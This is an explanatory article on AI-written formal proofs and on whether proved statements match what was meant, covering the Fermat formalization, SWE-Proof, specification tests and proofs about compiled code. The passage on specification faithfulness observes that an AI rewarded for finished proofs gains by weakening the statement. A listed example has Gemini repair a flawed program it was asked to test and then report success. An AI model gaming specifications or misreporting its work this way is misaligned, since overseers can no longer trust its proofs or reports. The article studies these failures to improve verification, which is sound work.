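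Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a formalization with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. AI agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually had other agents check that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had reasoned about but not calculated.

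The agents followed a published version of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to discover the overall argument. They also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human-led Lean projects.

Prove2Me checked each proof against only the statements it used. The morning after the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the next day it built them as a single Lean project. Comparator then confirmed the statement and the axioms and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it.

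The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 was a harder test because there was no existing proof to translate. The non-profit behind Lean had rechecked the new proof by the next day.

### What people supplied

| Proof | People supplied | AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| CertiCoq | A similar finished proof, the order of work, some proof ideas, two corrected tactics | Theorem statements, helper lemmas, nearly all of the proof, the counterexample |
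| CertiGC | The collector, earlier proof work, limits on changing definitions, approval of the invariant | The proposed invariant and most of the repairs |
| Move | The typing rules, key choices of data representation, the division into lemmas | The formal model of how programs run, the soundness statements, most of the invariant, the proofs |
| Fermat | The goal, a published proof, existing Lean libraries, occasional priorities | The intermediate statements, their review and their proofs |

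AI systems contribute ideas to these proofs as well as routine work. Codex found the CertiGC invariant, and Claude found most of the one for Move. In both cases, an expert was there to decide whether the invariant was acceptable and to stop unproductive attempts. For Fermat, other agents did much of this reviewing, with a published proof to guide them.

These are also success stories, written mostly by people who took part. They show what is possible under good conditions, but not how often an AI system would succeed on an arbitrary program.

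### SWE-Proof and ordinary bug reports

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a more ordinary task, fixing bugs in large Python projects from bug reports. They added a formal specification, a reference solution and a proof to each of the 500 tasks in the existing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They did this in three verification systems: Lean, Velvet (which is built on Lean) and Nagini (a verifier for Python).

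In one report, a plotting program that calculates a plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points cuts off part of a graph. The specification requires the boundary box to contain every original point and each of its four sides to touch at least one. Verifying the whole plotting library would be impractical, so axioms describe the existing functions that the new code calls.

AI agents wrote these materials, and each task had to pass a series of checks. Some were mechanical:

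- The reference solution had to satisfy the specification, and the original buggy code had to fail.
- Most small alterations to the reference solution, such as a changed operator, also had to fail.
- The proof could not use `sorry` or similar bypasses.
- The official fix had to pass the benchmark's original tests.

Other language models then looked for inputs that violated an axiom, correct programs that the specification would reject, and incorrect programs that it would accept. They also compared the reference solution with the official fix and checked that the specification didn't reveal the fix. Another check ran a version of the solution against the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

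The method worked for 242 of 266 Python tasks from a harder benchmark. Most failures were on tasks that only renamed or moved code, so there was no change in behaviour to specify.

Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges cover the three verification systems.

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
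| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof) |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof) |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

The two columns can come from separate runs, which is why the second is sometimes slightly higher. In the audit, language models looked for inputs on which the agent's fix and the official one behaved differently, and found them for nearly a third of the fixes that had passed the tests. Ma and colleagues give this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

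Writing its own specification did not help the agent, even though it could nearly always prove that its code met that specification. In a separate experiment, only 46.0% to 61.4% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour, which means that code can be proved to meet such a specification and still contain the bug.

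A correct specification helped a great deal, but the English version led to more passes on the hidden tests than any of the formal ones. The agent seems to have benefited from being told exactly what the code should do, whether or not the description was formal. A formal specification also makes a proof possible. The 80.0% and 93.6–95.0% figures are hard to compare because the audit looked for any difference from the official fix, while a proof covers only what the specification describes.

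The proofs are also about models of the Python code. Three language-model judges decided, by majority vote, whether each model matched the submitted fix.

### Trusting and maintaining proofs that nobody reads

A reader who trusts the checkers has to understand only the theorem's statement to rely on the Fermat proof, and that statement is about whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents defined many objects that are more complicated, but none appear in the statement. A bad definition could therefore have made the proof harder to finish, but it couldn't have changed what the theorem means.

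Theorems about software rarely have such short statements. The Move theorem depends on definitions of the language and its borrow checker, and it has 23 conditions on the starting state alone. A reader has to understand all of this to know what the theorem guarantees, though it is still far less to read than the full 39,000 lines.

An unreadable proof can be hard to maintain. According to Claude's own assessment of the Fermat proof, which Anthropic published, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 proof files needed individual repairs. A complete build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

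AI can do much of this maintenance, as the quick addition of vectors to Move suggests, so an untidy proof is less of a problem than it would be for a human team. But the project then depends on access to a capable model, and Paraskevopoulou points out that the best models are commercial services.

The loss of understanding is harder to repair. During the Move project, failed proofs exposed three errors in the typing rules. One was a design error that made the checker reject valid programs, and the Move team fixed it. People learned about these errors because Sergey was following the proof closely. If agents had kept changing things until Lean accepted the result, the team might never have found the design error.

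Anthropic removed the comments from the Fermat files before publication because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Many of the named theorems are proved only in the special cases the argument required. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, called the result extraordinary and said that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. In Claude's assessment, Mathlib couldn't accept the files as they stand. Claude suggests that people write general, readable versions of the useful parts, using the existing proof as a reference.

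## Whether the proved statement says what was meant

No proof checker can verify that a theorem's statement, even a short one, matches what its author meant. A kernel compares formal expressions with each other, and what someone wants from a program is not a formal expression. Writing that intention down in Lean produces another formal statement, which may also be wrong.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define the goal for programs. Let $R_I$ be the set of all input-output pairs that the user would accept, and $R_F$ the set that the specification accepts. The specification is faithful if

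$$R_F = R_I$$

If $R_F$ has extra pairs, the specification is too weak, and a verifier may certify a wrong program. If $R_F$ lacks some pairs, the specification is too strong, and a correct program may fail to verify. People tend to notice a specification that is too strong because they look for the reason the proof failed. One that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to it, and an AI system rewarded for finished proofs gains by weakening the statement.

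### Five ways to prove the wrong thing

The spending theorem, that the total stays within 100, also holds for a gate that refuses everything:

```lean
def closedGate (total request : Nat) : Nat := total

theorem closedGate_le (t r : Nat) (h : t ≤ 100) :
    closedGate t r ≤ 100 := h
```

Apart from the name, the theorem is the same as the one for the useful gate, and its proof is shorter. The specification also needs to require that a payment within the limit goes through, so that if `t + r ≤ 100`, the new total is `t + r`. `closedGate` fails this requirement when the total is 0 and the request is 30. If the specification also requires that a refused request leave the total unchanged, it determines the gate's answer for every input and contains as much information as the program. People usually specify much less than this for larger programs.

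A missing requirement is one of several ways to prove the wrong thing.

| What goes wrong | Example with the spending gate |
|---|---|
| Somebody weakens the theorem. | "Some limit holds for all lists of requests" becomes "for each list of requests, some limit holds". A gate that accepts everything passes the weaker version, because any single list has a finite total. |
| The assumptions can never hold together. | "If an 8-bit request is above 255, the gate refuses it." No 8-bit number is above 255, so this is true of every gate. |
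| A definition makes the claim trivial. | The author defines the money spent as whatever total the gate records. A gate that pays every request and records 0 then stays within the limit. |
| A requirement is missing. | `closedGate` satisfies the theorem. |
| The model leaves out the failure. | The model handles one request at a time. On the real server, two requests for 20 arrive together, both find a total of 80, and both go through. |

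AI systems have made mistakes like these when translating ordinary language into formal statements. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave translation models some deliberately false steps, such as "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right number is 45). Kimina, a model trained to write Lean statements, produced

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
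```

Kimina had made `x` a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable. When the step was correct, Kimina made `x` a real number, as it should have. All four specially trained translators often turned false claims into provable ones, and those best at translating correct claims did it most often. General-purpose models did it much less often.

Lean's error messages can cause mistranslations. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that a system for checking students' proofs had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices with incompatible dimensions. The faulty step didn't compile in Lean, so the system corrected it and then checked a step the student hadn't written.

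*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks kept their meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% both compiled and satisfied two language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. One translation included a condition about loops in the plane but left the loop out of it, so the condition always held. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by about 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges rejected.

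Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review of the 54 it rejected found only 4 translation errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements. The textbooks are also public and may have been in the models' training data. Textbook mathematics is easy to translate because Lean's library already contains its definitions.

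Models of real systems are harder to get right. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. Etcd uses a published protocol called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

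### What testing found in lean-zip

lean-zip is a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. In a March 2026 talk, De Moura summed up the achievement as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of its main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

This guarantee is useful but limited. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The guarantee also covers decompression only for files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way.

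*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of such attacks. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told the agent to look for vulnerabilities. The agent ran 16 fuzzers (programs that feed random or altered inputs to other software) for about 19 hours and found two bugs in more than 105 million runs.

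One was a denial-of-service bug in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes crashed the program. No theorems had been proved about the archive reader, so the bug did not show that any proof was wrong.

The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve $n$ bytes, the runtime added 24 for its own records. With $n = 2^{64} - 1$, the sum wrapped around to 23, much as 80 + 200 became 24 in the 8-bit gate. A program could then write far more than 23 bytes into the reserved space. The error was in the trusted base, so lean-zip's theorems could not have excluded it.

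The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, which is impressive because libraries of this kind have had such errors for decades. The phrase "proved for every possible input" was accurate for the property in the theorem, but it was misleading as a description of the library.

### Wrong specifications and smaller cases

libcrux is a cryptographic library maintained by the company Cryspen. Among other things, it implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a compressed number $y$ of $d$ bits:

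$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

Adding $2^{d-1}$, half the divisor, before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the formal specification used 1664 instead. That is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3329, and the specification's author seems to have copied it from there. For $d = 4$ and $y = 1$, the specification gives 312 and the standard gives 208.

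The program's code was correct, so checking the proof that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings accepted the proof without checking it, much like a `sorry`. The same post describes another error in the specification and a lemma, also unchecked, stating that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

The two companies' accounts of where bugs occur are compatible, despite their public dispute. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes for Cryspen that bugs have repeatedly turned up in the unverified parts of such libraries, and reports two specification errors over nine years in an older library, HACL*. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a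 bug in libcrux's verified code turned out to be wrong, at least if specifications and proofs count as part of that code.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay also known as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, collects smaller examples:

- The essay's authors gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini repaired the program, tested the repaired version and reported success.
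- Someone who translates Python into Lean might prove that the translation preserves each program's behaviour, but only on the presumption that the program terminates. The essay calls such a proof basically useless.
- The proof assistant ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted. With that feature one can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3, because the meaning of the plus sign has changed.
- A computer scientist believed he had solved a major problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and reported only a few errors. In a proof, those errors may mean that the theorem is false.

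### Fixing the statement and reviewing it

The simplest precaution is for people to write the statement before any AI system starts on the proof. Comparator can then catch any later change to the statement, but not a mistake in the original, such as the one in the ML-KEM specification that Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote.

If an AI system drafts the statement, people can review it line by line against the requirement. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a web page that shows each Lean statement beside the English version from a paper. The team found most of the errors in its statements only after building the page.

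Reviewers still miss errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the difficult statements, and the majority did not notice that one theorem was false because it lacked a condition. Agarwal and colleagues found that a language-model judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught.

Reviewers can also compare two formalizations of the same text. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) examines whether two AI agents working independently arrive at the same one. A proof assistant can help, because the equivalence of two formal statements can itself be proved as a theorem. Zhang and colleagues proved 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent, and the other 70 remained undecided. Disagreement is a useful sign that a requirement is ambiguous, but two agents can also agree because they misread the text in the same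 way.

### Testing the statement

People can test a specification as they test a program. Agarwal and colleagues use the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, with −1 as the answer if the number isn't there. Four kinds of test expose four different mistakes:

- The specification should accept the valid input 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. One that demands strictly increasing numbers rejects it.
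- It should reject the unsorted input 3, 2, 3. One that checks only the length accepts it.
- It should accept −1 as the answer to a search for 24. One that allows only positions in the list rejects it.
- It should reject 3 as the answer to a search for 20, because the first 20 is at position 1. One that accepts any matching position lets it through.

They applied such tests to 581 harder tasks from a programming contest site, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. For 77.8% of the tasks, the best of six models in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test. Adding tests steadily lowered the scores, so a small set of tests makes specifications look better than they are.

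*VerusEval* (2026) gives a specification credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification also accepts the input. Otherwise a specification could pass the test by excluding valid inputs.

Another method, which Ma and colleagues used for SWE-Proof, is to break the program on purpose and check that it no longer meets the specification. Replacing `gate` with `closedGate` is one such change, but the spending theorem holds for both, so the specification is missing a requirement. *SpecRL* (2026) similarly counts how many plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers that are off by one, the specification rejects.

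The resulting scores are hard to interpret. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines an AI-written specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case. The verifier accepted this specification, but also accepted an empty one that is true of any output. A score based on broken programs gave the AI-written version 0.36, the empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The scores ranked the three correctly but didn't show that the AI-written version was too loose about outputs and too strict about inputs. The empty one scored above zero only because the verifier failed on one altered program for an unrelated reason. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also points out that when a task has several right answers, altering a correct program can produce another correct one, and the specification then loses marks for accepting it.

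All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the relevant behaviour. Every altered gate still handles one request at a time, so the tests would not reveal the problem of two requests arriving together.

### Proving that the assumptions can be met

To show that a theorem's assumptions don't contradict each other, an author can give one example that meets all of them. For the gate, a total of 0 is enough. Kimina's theorem has no such example, because one can prove that no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. The check is most useful for long lists of assumptions, like the 23 conditions on the starting state in the Move theorem.

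Finding one case that satisfies a theorem's assumptions doesn't show that they hold in the cases people care about. A theorem might assume that the agent sends no requests, which is possible but excludes every case of interest.

Cornish and colleagues use a broader test. They try both to prove each translated statement and to refute it by finding values that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. If they can prove the translation of a false claim, the translation must be wrong. The test can't detect every change of meaning, because a translator that turned every true claim into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would pass.

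### Deriving the statement from an existing program

For some tasks, the requirement is already written in a formal language. For example, if an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the translation should behave like the original. People can define "behaves like the original" once, and software can then write the specification for each program.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applies this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, with a tool called rocq-dove:

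1. The tool reads a Rocq definition or theorem statement and generates the specification that a correct Lean translation has to meet.
2. An AI agent writes the translation.
3. Another program converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one language.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that they are equivalent.
5. A grader checks the proof, its statement and its assumptions.

AI agents translated and verified 1,237 of the book's 1,276 statements without help. The remaining 39 depended on six very difficult ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years for the whole task.

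The difficult part was defining "equivalent". The usual definition, isomorphism, requires functions that convert each version into the other and back without loss. But any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, because one can map a proof of either to a proof of the other. "True" would then count as a correct translation of "my compiler is correct". The tool therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

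The grader also has to guard against contradictions. The Rocq source might assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties without defining them. An agent could then define them in Lean as a type with no members while keeping the assumption that the type has members. This contradiction would let the agent prove any two things equivalent.

With this method, people review one definition instead of 1,276 specifications. It works only where the requirement has already been expressed in some form, and a correct translation keeps any mistakes in the original. The risk of copying mistakes is greater when a language model infers a specification from a program that may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), some AI-written specifications would have let a faulty program pass. In over half of these cases, the faulty program had misled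 the model, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%.

### What "verified" promises

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved, and of what. Keles contrasts proofs with bug reports, which describe one failure that anyone can try to reproduce. A proof covers every input, and an error in a definition or model can undermine all of it. Readers used to assume that projects like CompCert and seL4 had proved something worthwhile because the work was so laborious that researchers staked their reputations on it, and because reviewers examined the projects and other people built on them. AI now produces far more proofs than such a community can examine.

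Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) notes that "correct" ordinarily means free of bugs, while in verification it means that a program meets its specification. Several programs that pad text to a given width have been proved correct in the second sense, but they count characters instead of measuring the space the text takes up on the screen. When the text is one letter with several marks attached, the Lean version adds three dashes too few, although its theorem is true.

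Few people on the other side defend the broad use of "verified", and Bhargavan also asks for precise statements of what a proof covers. The two sides disagree mainly about how much work the proof saves. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) replies that the statement a person has to read can be short even when its proof is long, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

Dalal's experiment tests that reply on a much longer statement. VEIL adds privacy to cryptographic proof systems, so that they reveal only that a claim is true. Its security rested on about 30 pages of arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Claude formalized those arguments in Lean. Dalal notes that a person may have to check a thousand lines of definitions and statements for a full cryptographic protocol.

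Getting the statement right took dozens of rounds of review and most of the human effort. Claude repeatedly got the order of "for every" and "there exists" wrong. It also gave the attacker too little information, which would have made the protocol look safer than it was. The team had to design some of the basic definitions itself. Dalal recommends that people write the whole statement by hand next time.

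Even so, Dalal found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the paper. The human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalization usually takes about ten times as long. It also revealed that one protocol had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than the paper claimed.

The practitioners' reply therefore holds at a thousand lines, but it is less reassuring, because reviewing the statement became the main job and required experts. The statement also gets longer as the proof covers more. If the theorem has to cover the compiler, the chip or the temperature inside a reactor, someone has to describe each of these formally, and reviewers have to check the descriptions.

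### Proofs and their readers

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) recounts one of their reasons, which was that mathematical proofs are social processes. Mathematicians come to trust a proof because others read, discuss and use it, and few people would do that for a long, tedious proof about a program.

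A kernel answers much of this objection, since it checks every step of even a very long proof, but people still have to read the statement to see whether it says what was meant. OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the fundamental forces, came with about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page explanation. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists accepted the proof after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, though they did not claim to understand the explanation fully.

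A critic then questioned whether the proved statement matched the prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that, under the problem's official description, proving a weak form of existence counts only if the solver also establishes further properties, and that OpenAI proved only the weak form. A kernel cannot settle this dispute because it is about what the problem requires.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports another mismatch, in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the article, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

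Both problems are famous, and experts examined the statements within weeks. The specification of a company's payment gate may have only one reader, possibly its author.

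## Proofs about software as it runs

Even a theorem that states exactly what its author meant is about a formal model, while a computer runs machine code. People connect the two in three main ways. They write the program in the proof assistant and generate the running code from it, translate existing source code into the proof assistant, or describe the processor formally and prove facts about the compiled instructions.

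### Programs written in the proof assistant

Lean is also a programming language, so the spending gate can run as written. Lean's compiler translates the functions into C, which an ordinary C compiler turns into machine code. Rocq has a similar process called extraction, which usually produces OCaml code, and CompCert is compiled from code extracted this way. The function in the theorem is also the source code, so nobody has to build a separate model.

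The trusted base still includes both compilers and the runtime. For example, a processor's registers typically hold 64 bits, so the compiled gate has to call a separate library for requests too big to fit in a register. `run_le` is true of the running gate only if that library adds correctly. The memory error reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* was in this layer. Replacing Rocq's extraction with CertiCoq would shrink the layer.

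This route suits new programs. Most of the software that AI systems depend on is already written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust, and rewriting it all would be an enormous project.

### Source code translated into the proof assistant

Aeneas and Hax are tools that translate Rust programs into the languages of proof assistants, including Lean. Rust suits this because its compiler already ensures that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can use it. Aeneas can therefore turn a function that changes data in place into one that returns the new value. Take a Rust version of the gate:

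```rust
fn pay(total: &mut u8, request: u8) {
    let sum = *total + request;
    if sum <= 100 { *total = sum; }
}
```

The translation looks roughly like this:

```lean
def pay (total request : U8) : Result U8 := do
  let sum ← total + request
  if sum ≤ 100#u8 then ok sum else ok total
```

In the Rust version, `&mut` lets the function change the caller's total. The Lean version returns the new total instead. `Result` means the function either returns a number or fails, and `←` continues only if the addition succeeded. For a total of 80 and a request of 200, the sum of 280 doesn't fit in 8 bits, so the Lean version fails.

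The compiled program may accept the payment, depending on how it was built. A debug build of the Rust code stops with an error when a number overflows, but a release build normally wraps around, as `gate8` does. A theorem that covers only successful runs would miss this bug. If the author also has to prove that `pay` never fails, the author will find the bug while attempting the proof, and after a repair the two versions agree.

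Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a pipeline that uses both tools on cryptographic code. It began as a collaboration with the Ethereum Foundation on zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. The pipeline translates Rust libraries such as Plonky3 and RISC Zero into Lean and connects them to ArkLib and CompPoly, two libraries of formal specifications. The goal is to prove that the production code matches the abstract mathematics.

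One piece of that mathematics is the folding step of a protocol called FRI, which checks that a long list of numbers consists of values of a polynomial of low degree. Any polynomial $f$ splits into even and odd parts, $f(x) = e(x^2) + x\,o(x^2)$. Folding combines the parts with a random number $\alpha$ into a polynomial $g = e + \alpha\,o$ of about half the degree. The Rust code has only the values of $f$, so it computes

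$$g(x^2) = \frac{f(x)+f(-x)}{2} + \alpha\,\frac{f(x)-f(-x)}{2x}$$

The specification describes polynomials, while the code operates on arrays of numbers, so the theorem has to connect the two. Runtime Verification warns that a bug in a single folding step silently invalidates every proof the machine produces.

Fast cryptographic code is awkward to translate. It often stores numbers in an altered form that makes multiplication faster, so the proof also has to relate each stored number to the one it represents. It also uses special instructions that process several numbers at once, often in Rust code marked "unsafe", where the compiler no longer enforces all the rules that Aeneas relies on. Somebody then has to model the functions in that code by hand, and these models become part of the trusted base, along with the translation tool and the Rust compiler. Anthropic recently found a new bug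 in the compiler, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

Some teams write the whole model by hand and connect it to the code later. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers on the Monad blockchain began a Rocq proof before any code existed, working from a document about how much money accounts must keep in reserve. Within a few weeks, the proof attempt exposed a bug in the design. The engineers later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to their model.

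Without that last step, the proof is only a way to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formalization, mostly in Lean, of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which concurrent operations run). Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but point out that they don't settle whether the code is correct.

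### Machine code and a model of the processor

The third route starts from the compiled program. Its formal model is a description of the processor's state: the contents of the registers and memory, and the address of the next instruction. Each kind of instruction has a definition of how it changes that state. On a 64-bit RISC-V processor, for example, the instruction that adds registers $a$ and $b$ and puts the result in register $d$ has the effect

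$$r_d' = (r_a + r_b) \bmod 2^{64}$$

after which the processor moves on to the next instruction. Overflow is part of the definition, so the model wraps around wherever the real program does. When the program asks the operating system for something, such as the contents of a file, the model also needs a rule for what Linux may do in response.

A proof about the compiled instructions doesn't require trusting the compiler. If the compiler mistranslates the gate in a way that breaks the property, the property can't be proved of the resulting instructions. The proof does rely on models of the processor and the operating system, and the hardware has to behave as its model describes.

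Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that verifying machine code instead of source code is worth the longer proofs. One processor model works for programs from every compiler and language, including hand-written machine code, and it is smaller than a full model of a programming language. The proofs are longer because machine code has no types or named variables, so the prover has to reconstruct information that was explicit in the source code. The extra length matters much less when an AI system writes the proof and nobody has to read it.

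### From fuzz tests to theorems

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short function that passes arbitrary bytes to a library:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decode_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes and reports any crash. A test can also contain assertions, for instance that compressing and then decompressing the data gives back the original. The test is therefore already a written requirement that no input makes the function crash or violate an assertion.

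Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, used such tests. They turned each requirement into a theorem about the compiled program, and Claude wrote the proof for Rocq's kernel to check. They obtained proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions:

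- The program is a single-threaded RISC-V binary, and it is static, meaning that all the library code it needs is in one file.
- It runs on a formal model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.

Under these conditions, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The work took a few weeks, and the proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. That is about three times as long as the seL4 proof. At that length, the 239 proofs would total roughly 143 million lines, which is much closer to 180 million than to the billion lines Keles mentions.

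Using existing tests avoided much of the trouble with specifications, because the libraries' maintainers had already decided what to test. But the requirement is so modest that an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The theorem also doesn't cover library code that the entry point never reaches.

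### Bugs that years of fuzzing had missed

A failed proof often points to a bug, as with the gate in 8-bit arithmetic. РБК-Україна reports that the project uncovered hundreds of hidden errors. They included:

- a counter in a decompression routine that could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside the permitted memory
- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
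- a read outside the permitted memory that depended on the order of operations on open files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used parser for XML, a common text format for data
- a logic error that allowed a way around a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzing had missed the bug in the image decoder. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because they can run many more of them, and a random search is unlikely to find the right 64 million bytes. The theorem covers only inputs up to a size limit, so if the bug had needed a 65 MB input, the theorem would have been true and the bug would still be there.

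Claude repaired the faulty code in some libraries and then proved the repaired versions, so the theorems for those libraries don't cover copies installed before the repair. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them. The 239 entry points are therefore the successes among a larger number of attempts.

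Finding bugs may not require a machine-checked proof. In a separate Anthropic experiment that Help Net Security describes, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs in four libraries. Given only the source code, the model found 11 of the bugs by reviewing it, 8 by writing informal correctness proofs, and none by AI-assisted fuzzing. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug violated, it found all 21 with informal proofs and only one with fuzzing. Some of the newer models could recall many of the older bugs from training, so these figures may be too high. Still, the experiment suggests that careful reasoning about what the code should do finds most of these bugs, even without a kernel to check the reasoning. An informal proof can't rule out further bugs, though, and the same experiment turned up 316 others that nobody had been looking for.

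### The same approach on an ordinary PC

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. The Anthropic and Theorem binaries also used musl, a small, simple version of the C standard library. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people use x86 or ARM processors and the larger library glibc, which programs load at startup.

A library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions, so strictly speaking the RISC-V theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is still good evidence about the x86 version, because most memory errors are in the C source and the compiler would carry them over to both versions. The evidence is weakest for errors that exist in only one version, such as a mistake in hand-written x86 assembly.

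The security companies Zellic and V12 began working on x86 in mid-September 2026, and Leip presented their first result on 30 October. The x86 instruction set is much more complex than RISC-V, but glibc caused much of the difficulty. Before its own code begins, a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. For example, glibc compares two strings during start-up, and on the processor in question it uses an optimized routine of 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. The musl routine for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches.

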